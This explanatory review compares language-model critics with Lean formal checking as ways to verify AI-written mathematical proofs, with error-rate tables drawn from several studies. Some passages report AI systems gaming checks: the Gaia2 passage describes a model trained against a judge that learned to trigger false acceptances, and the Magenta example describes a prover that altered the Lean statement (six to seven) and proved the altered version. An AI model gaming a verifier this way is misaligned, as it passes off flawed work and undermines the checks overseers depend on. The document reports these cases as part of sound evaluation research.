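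Random sampling changes which problems the accepted proofs come from, but not the chance that the critic will accept any given wrong attempt. Revision and training can change that chance too. If a model rewrites a proof after every objection, the flaws the critic can detect tend to disappear first, leaving the ones it misses. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary proofs then understates the risk, because ordinary flawed proofs contain plenty of detectable errors.

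Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, discuss an extreme case. An earlier system revised its solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems in response to its own critic. On 28 of them, it produced a solution that the critic gave full marks in five separate readings. Most of these solutions were completely wrong, according to a grader that had a reference solution. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of missing the flaws, a wrong solution would pass all five only once in 100,000 times. Dang and colleagues traced the failures to a loophole in the critic's instructions, which were the same for every reading.

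Their remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, along with its negation. The fresh copy does not see the argument that made the claim look plausible. If it proves the negation, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach. An automatic grader with reference solutions gave the full system, using Claude Opus 4.6, 85.7% on the same kind of problems, compared with 23.8% for a single attempt.

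Revision can work well if the critic is good enough. Shao and colleagues let their system revise proofs until one passed all 64 readings or the budget ran out. Experts judged 20 of 24 competition problems fully solved, and the proofs of those 20 had passed every reading. On the other four, the system typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging evidence for requiring proofs to pass every reading by a specially trained critic, though 24 problems are too few to rule out occasional false acceptances.

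Training a model against a critic selects for passing proofs in the same way, but over many more proofs. In *Gaia2* (2026), which studies AI agents rather than proofs, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to trigger false acceptances until the researchers added another check.

Shao and colleagues regularly retrain their critic on new proofs for this reason. In the last two rounds, the critic and meta-verifier labelled those proofs without human help. If the critic raised no valid objection in any of its readings, the proof counted as correct. The labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but the critic cannot learn from this procedure to catch a flaw that it misses in every reading.

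A critic's error rate can also become outdated when the model that writes the proofs improves. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on a programming benchmark, a fixed set of tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes. For critics that give scores, setting a new threshold for each model may solve the problem. Among 19 scoring models on MATH-500, the effect disappeared after Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed.

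Ospanov and colleagues gave critics olympiad proofs that were designed to mislead. The two expert graders agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Taking the most common grade from 16 readings helped only a little. Of four models the researchers examined more closely, three graded too high by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was slightly too harsh, as it was on IMO-GradingBench.

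The study did not grade ordinary proofs of the same problems for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the proofs being designed to mislead. They do suggest that a critic's good results on typical AI-written proofs poorly predict how it will handle proofs that a person or a training process has shaped to pass.

### Searching for a formal proof

Repeated attempts affect formal proof checking differently. If someone fixes a faithful Lean statement of a false theorem before the search begins, a correct kernel will reject every purported proof of it, whether there are 50 or 50 million. More search cannot make the statement unfaithful, so a purported proof can pass only through a flaw in the checker or in how the user runs it. That risk does grow with more search, because a system that tries enough proofs might find a bug like the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

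The protection disappears if the system that searches for proofs also writes the statement. Suppose each new translation of a false theorem has a 2% chance of being unfaithful in a way that makes it provable. With 50 independent translations, the chance that at least one is provable is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. The system will keep a provable one, because the faithful translations have no proof. A critic that catches 90% of the bad translations would reduce the figure to about 10%, but selection would then also favour translations that the critic wrongly accepts.

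Fixing the statement first avoids this. A person has to check only one statement and its definitions, however many proofs the system tries, and a tool such as comparator can confirm that the final proof proves that statement. Even if nobody checked the translation, the risk would stay at the original 2% as long as the system could not replace the translation after a failed search. No equivalent step can be completed in advance for a critic of written proofs, because each new attempt is a new text that it could misjudge.

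The advantage applies only to the theorem. If the pipeline is also meant to check the written argument, someone has to check and finalize the translation of every step before the search starts.

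## Checker and critic on the same proofs

When a formal pipeline and a critic check the same proof, their verdicts can combine in four ways. The table applies the first section's invented error rates to 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are correct. The critic has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 15%, while the pipeline's rates are 0.5% and 60%. The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently.

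| Critic | Formal pipeline | Correct proofs | Flawed proofs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 102 | 0.35 | 99.7% |
| Accepts | Does not accept | 153 | 69.65 | 69% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 18 | 3.15 | 85% |
| Rejects | Does not accept | 27 | 626.85 | 4% |

Acceptance by both the prover and the critic is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but they may not be. A subtly wrong argument for a true theorem can pass both checks because the critic misses the flaw and the prover finds its own proof.

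If the pipeline accepts a proof and the critic rejects it, the likely explanations are that the critic's objection is mistaken, that the argument is bad but the theorem is true, or that the formal statement doesn't match the original. A person can often tell which by reading the objection and the formal statement.

The hardest case is a proof that only the critic accepts, because either the critic missed a flaw or the pipeline failed on a valid proof. Guo and colleagues found that LeanSide marked 11 of 56 correct student proofs as containing an error, so a failed check alone does not show which happened. A disproof is much better evidence, and Che and colleagues used disproofs to catch unfaithful statements that a critic had accepted.

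The two checks agree on 76% of the proofs in the table, but this is weak evidence of how accurate either one is. The four totals would be the same if the critic were perfect and the pipeline failed to accept 69% of correct proofs and accepted 3% of flawed ones. They would also be the same if the pipeline were perfect and the critic accepted 25% of flawed proofs and rejected 17% of correct ones. The totals provide only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of correct proofs and two error rates for each check. Measuring the error rates therefore requires finding out which proofs are actually correct.

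### Proofs written in prose and Lean together

LeanPRM, the source of several critic scores in an earlier section, obtains Lean verdicts on written proofs without translating them afterwards. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorems that already had Lean statements. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code for it. The researchers wanted to collect genuine mistakes, so they withheld Lean's response from the model, which would otherwise have repaired its mistakes or given up.

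Lean then ran the code. Each sentence had its own code, so an error message pointed to a particular sentence. A second model read the message and decided whether the fault was in the mathematics or only in the code. If only the code was at fault, the model could repair it once without changing the mathematics. The researchers labeled the steps before the first failure "correct" and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect", then used these labels to train critics that read only the prose.

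This failure shows why the second model's decision matters. The theorem is that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The written proof sets n = dk and uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, with x = 2^d, y = 1 and m = k. This argument is valid, so a critic would have been right to accept it. But Lean reported an error at the step that uses this fact, because the code cited it in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept.

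The second model put 35.8% of all failed attempts down to problems like this one. To check its decisions, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of 30 flagged steps from each of six classes of error. Without seeing the labels, it judged whether each step was true and adequately justified:

| Class of the first error | Share of failed attempts | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| *Formalization* | | |
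| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Misapplied theorem | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Other | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Misused automation | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| *Mathematics* | | |
| Unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

Opus 5 judged 77–93% of the steps in the formalization classes sound. Weighted by how common each class is, the steps it judged sound account for at least 43% of all failed attempts, even if every step in the unaudited classes was wrong. This share is partly a result of the design, because the model writing the proofs did not see Lean's messages. With them, it would have fixed many of its coding mistakes.

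In another audit, Opus 5 read whole proofs and gave a usable answer for 99 of them. It disputed one of the 52 proofs that Lean and the second model had labelled correct. Of the 47 they had labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20. So 20 of the 21 disagreements were the ambiguous kind, in which the critic accepts a proof and the checker does not.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was classified as a formalization problem, which left 6,370 proofs labelled correct and 4,264 labelled incorrect. These labels are still unreliable. In the two largest classes of mathematical failure, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps sound, and the researchers believe that most of these were valid steps that the second model had misclassified. These two classes make up about half of the remaining failures, so at that rate at least a fifth of the proofs labelled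 incorrect failed in Lean at a step that Opus 5 would call sound.

Opus 5 is a critic too, so its audit cannot fully settle a disagreement between critics and Lean. If it missed real errors, it overstated the number of sound steps. But missed errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. If every flagged step in the two mathematical classes were wrong, Opus 5 would have missed 43% of the real errors there. Even if it missed errors at the same rate in the formalization classes, about 75% of the steps in those classes would have to be sound to produce the counts in the table.

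### The proofs that all four critics mislabelled

The researchers also set aside 200 of these proofs as a benchmark, half labelled correct and half incorrect. A critic succeeds on a proof only if it labels every step the same way Lean and the second model did. Claude Opus 5 did this for 80.3% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 71.7%.

In their original runs, all four models mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one. Either the models have the same blind spots or something is wrong with the labels.

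Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discuss a few of these proofs in detail and explain others by the labelling conventions. One proof is supposed to show that a sum of quadratics has two distinct zeros, but it stops after its nineteenth step, which introduces the letter S for a sum of coefficients. The convention is to mark the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, but the critics' prompt did not mention this. All four models accepted all 19 steps, which is defensible for each step on its own, although an unfinished proof should fail as a whole.

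In another example, the label itself looks wrong. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. In the proof, each number has a record of which of the nine primes below 26 appear to an odd power in its factorization, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible records. The product of two numbers with the same record is a perfect square.

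The fifth step is the claim, argued by induction, that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching records. Lean failed on this step, and according to the paper, the written argument does not justify the count. But the argument seems sound. If n is greater than 512, two of the numbers must have the same record. Setting them aside leaves n − 2 numbers, which by induction contain at least (n − 514)/2 pairs. Adding the first pair gives (n − 512)/2.

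The gap is in the sixth step, which counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different one, although 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both equal 4². The gap is easy to close, because two pairs with the same square root already multiply to a fourth power, but the proof does not mention this case. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at the sixth step, and the benchmark counted both as wrong. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step.

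If the estimate from the audit applies to the benchmark, Lean stopped at a sound step in about 22 of the 100 proofs labelled incorrect. That could account for many of the 26, though they need not be the same proofs, and one example does not show that most of the 26 labels are wrong. The benchmark therefore measures both how well critics find errors and how well they predict where Lean will stop.

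The Lean labels are still useful for training. The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on them and another on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human step labels for shorter solutions. On IMO-GradingBench, the false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 67 percentage points after training on the Lean labels and 86 after training on the human ones. On Hard2Verify, the sums were 54 and 74 points. These sums are derived from balanced accuracies, which do not show which error fell more.

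It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from Lean. The researchers did not train a model on the same proofs with a critic's labels, so some of the gain may come from training on full proofs instead of short solutions. Training on Lean's standard may also make a critic too strict for human purposes. On ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution, a version trained for longer flagged a step too early in 158 cases at one stage of training and in 379 at a later stage.

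### The Ramanujan Challenge

LeanPRM has no human labels, but in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), people graded the written proof and the code in each submission to a public competition. The competition asked for proofs of ten formulas involving mathematical constants, of which eight already had unpublished proofs and two were open conjectures. One problem was to prove that a certain continued fraction equals 6/(3 − π). Anyone could check the formulas numerically, so the graders' main task was to judge the arguments.

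The organizers received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code. Most or all of the submitters used AI. After the researchers left out superseded versions, 137 submissions addressed the eight questions with known proofs.

Mathematicians who knew the problems graded the written proofs and the code for computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas without checking a full logical proof. A Lean expert graded the Lean code. A single grader marked each part as correct, partial or major issues. The grades were not fully independent, because the graders discussed submissions that included Lean code and consulted AI-generated summaries.

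The graders judged 54 of the 137 written proofs correct. They also judged the code correct in 25 submissions, all of which used Lean. The paper gives three shares that add up to 100%: 18% of the submissions had correct formal verification, 29% had correct written proofs, and the other 53% had neither. If these groups do not overlap, the counts are:

| | Written proof correct | Written proof not correct |
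|---|---|---|
| Lean code correct | 14 | 11 |
| Lean code not correct, or none | 40 | 72 |

Correct Lean code was only a modest sign that the written proof was correct. The written proof was correct in 14 of the 25 submissions with correct Lean code (56%) and in 40 of the 112 others (36%). In the other 11 of those 25, Lean had verified the theorem, but the written proof had at least one gap. Anyone who judged the written proofs by the Lean code would have wrongly accepted those 11 and failed to accept 40 correct ones, some of which had no Lean code.

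Unfinished Lean code was a clearer sign that the written proof was wrong. Only 11% of written proofs were correct when the accompanying Lean code contained an axiom or a placeholder such as `sorry`, compared with 49% when it contained neither. A capable submitter with a good AI system would probably do better at both the code and the written proof, so this difference does not show that finishing the code improved the proof.

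Even among submissions whose Lean code had no axioms or placeholders, the graders judged the code correct in only 58%. Lean code could also fail by not compiling or by using definitions that did not match the problem. One submission gave a complete and correct Lean proof of one of the open conjectures, a formula for an integral along a curve that comes from a knot. Of the three other Lean submissions for that conjecture, two did not formalize the theorem and one proved only partial results.

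#### Critics with and without a structured review

Sorani and colleagues then had three critics, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade each of the same submissions twice, once unaided and once after a structured review. In the review, scripts ran the Python programs, built the Lean projects and listed any placeholders and axioms. The critic then summarized the written proof and the code separately, noted problems in each, and checked the two summaries for conflicts. The total budget was the same with and without the review.

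The paper reports false positives as a share of all verdicts. With the review, they fell from 7.1% to 4.9% for written proofs and from 23.6% to 11.7% for code. Dividing instead by the number of verdicts on flawed items gives the false acceptance rates:

| | Unaided | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed written proofs accepted | 29 of 249 (11.6%) | 20 of 249 (8.0%) |
| Correct written proofs not accepted | 46 of 162 (28.4%) | 58 of 162 (35.8%) |
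| Flawed code accepted | 85 of 285 (29.8%) | 42 of 285 (14.7%) |

On written proofs, the review mostly made the critics stricter. The false acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points and the false rejection rate rose by 7.4, so balanced accuracy dropped from 80% to 78%. Even unaided, these critics rejected correct proofs more often than they accepted flawed ones, unlike most of the critics in earlier sections. They may have withheld full approval more readily because they could answer "partial".

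The review helped much more with code. It halved the false acceptance rate, and the critics also rejected correct code less often. They gave the same grade as the human graders 54.2% of the time without the review and 63.3% with it. Answering "partial" every time would also have scored 54.2%.

A likely reason for the difference is that scripts can record facts about code, such as whether it runs and whether a Lean theorem depends on an extra axiom, while a summary of a written proof is only another reading by the same model. The researchers did not test the parts of the review separately, so this is a guess. Access to Lean is probably not the whole explanation, because the critics could build the Lean projects themselves in both cases.

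### Giving a critic evidence from Lean

A critic and a formal pipeline can be combined in two simple ways. With the invented rates from the start of this section, accepting only proofs that pass both checks gives a false acceptance rate of 0.05% and a false rejection rate of 66%. Accepting proofs that pass either check gives a false acceptance rate of 10.5% and a false rejection rate of 9%. Both rules ignore why a proof failed in the pipeline.

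Wang and colleagues' FaithSieve uses Lean to test individual steps and gives the results to a critic. A language model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. It rates how suspicious each step looks, then selects the earliest suspicious step and up to six before it. The system turns the selected steps into precise claims and translates them into Lean. Another model call filters out translations that look unfaithful. A prover then tries to prove each remaining claim, or its negation if the claim looks wrong. A separate program checks purely numerical claims.

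In one example, a written proof derives a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. Lean proved that a is not 4/3 but did not verify the correct value, which the paper's explanation mistakenly gives as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level proofs, all written by GPT-4o and labelled by PhD students in mathematics. GPT-5.4 was the critic:

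| Proofs | Method | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 33 of 153 (21.6%) |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| University | FaithSieve | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |

The improvement is entirely in false rejections, which fell by more than half, even though people usually use Lean to catch errors that a critic misses. GPT-5.4 had to treat any unjustified claim as an error, so on its own it already caught about 95% of the flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. A Lean proof of a doubtful step lets the critic accept that step. The result might differ with a more lenient critic or with subtler errors than GPT-4o tends to make.

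Removing parts of the system shows when the formal evidence helps. The figures are the percentage of olympiad proofs that each version classified correctly:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| Small steps, no formal or numerical checks | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Full system | 93.7 | 89.1 |
| Full system, filter for unfaithful translations relaxed | 86.3 | 86.0 |
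| Full system, original steps not split | 72.3 | 77.7 |

Splitting the proof did not help GPT-5.4 until the system added the formal and numerical checks, whereas the smaller Qwen model improved mostly because of the splitting. GPT-5.4 did worse with poorly targeted formal evidence than with none. With the filter relaxed, its accuracy fell below that of the critic alone, and without the splitting it fell much further.

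The filter matters even though it is not very good. In a human audit of 135 translations, it passed 105 of the 115 faithful ones but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so 11% of the translations it passed were unfaithful. Six of the 13 unfaithful translations it passed were vacuous or trivial.

The formal checks also depend on the critic to choose which steps to examine. Lean cannot refute an error if the critic flags nothing suspicious near it. On the olympiad proofs, the system selected 32% of the small steps. In an audit of 25 flawed proofs, the selected steps included the first error in 23.

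FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per proof in a test of token use, 137 times as many as GPT-5.4 alone. Having a critic read each proof more times did not match FaithSieve's accuracy. On the university proofs, the critic classified 85.5% correctly with five readings and 87.0% with one, compared with 92.5% for FaithSieve. On 200 simpler reasoning tasks, FaithSieve was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for Qwen3.5-9B with 241 votes, which used about as many tokens.

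### Deciding what a failure means

Lean can also filter training data. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks AI-written solutions with Lean and uses the results to choose which ones to train on. The filter is meant to reduce false acceptances, which here are flawed solutions that enter the training data. A false rejection matters less than it would for a mathematician's only proof, because the model can write another solution. But if some topics are harder to formalize, the filter will leave them underrepresented in the data. The system mainly covers algebra, counting and probability, and often needs several computationally intensive rounds of corrections before the formal code runs.

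Magenta, the system described in *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sends failures back for correction. One model solves a problem, and another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer. A critic called the *statement judge* compares the statement with the problem, and must pass a faithful statement even if the answer looks wrong. A prover then attempts the proof. If this fails, an *error judge* decides whether the solver needs to correct the mathematics or the prover needs to correct the Lean code.

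One competition problem asks how many functions from a six-element set onto itself return every element to itself after six applications. The solver misread six as seven and answered 1, because only the identity function works for seven. The Lean statement correctly used six, so the claim that the answer is 1 was false. The prover changed the number to seven in its file and proved that version. Magenta requires the proof to match the accepted statement exactly, so this proof could not count. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the solver then found the correct answer, 396.

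On 93 competition problems with numerical answers, Magenta reached 100% accuracy with each of four solvers, which had scored between 74% and 91% on their own. The comparison favours Magenta because it could make up to 32 attempts at a solution, 512 at each statement and 4,096 at each proof. The figures measure the accuracy of final answers, not how accurately the system judges written proofs.

A separate test on 30 problems measured the statement judge's effect. With the judge, Magenta produced Lean proofs for 19 problems, and all 19 answers were correct. Without it, Magenta accepted the first statement that compiled and produced proofs for only 11 problems, five of which had the wrong answer. Three of those five proofs were for a weakened statement or one with the answer already built in. The judge thus reduced wrong acceptances from five to zero and increased the number of correct answers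 with a proof from 6 to 19, probably because a bad translation can make a correct answer unprovable.

Nineteen correct answers out of 19 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The test also would not detect an unfaithful statement that contained the correct answer.

The error judge must attribute an error to the Lean code whenever the evidence is ambiguous. This protects valid solutions but leads to more attempts to repair the code. Leang and colleagues examined 14 errors that the judge had attributed to the mathematics. Four were misreadings of the problem, four were unsupported steps, three were calculation errors and one was an invalid construction. The judge had attributed the other two to the mathematics after repeated repairs to the code failed. LeanPRM's second model makes the same kind of decision, and the LeanPRM audit suggests that a language model can often mistake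 a coding problem for a mathematical one.

Feedback from Lean mainly reduced the number of problems left without a proof. When the researchers discarded the feedback and tried new proofs instead, the smallest solver still solved 29 of the 30 problems in the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, down from all 30. Its first answer to the remaining problem was wrong, so no proof of that answer could exist. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same change reduced the number of problems solved from all six to one.

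Leang and colleagues found gaps between the written explanations and the Lean proofs even on the olympiad problems that Magenta solved. They added another critic to compare the two, and counted a solution as complete only if it passed both Lean and this comparison.
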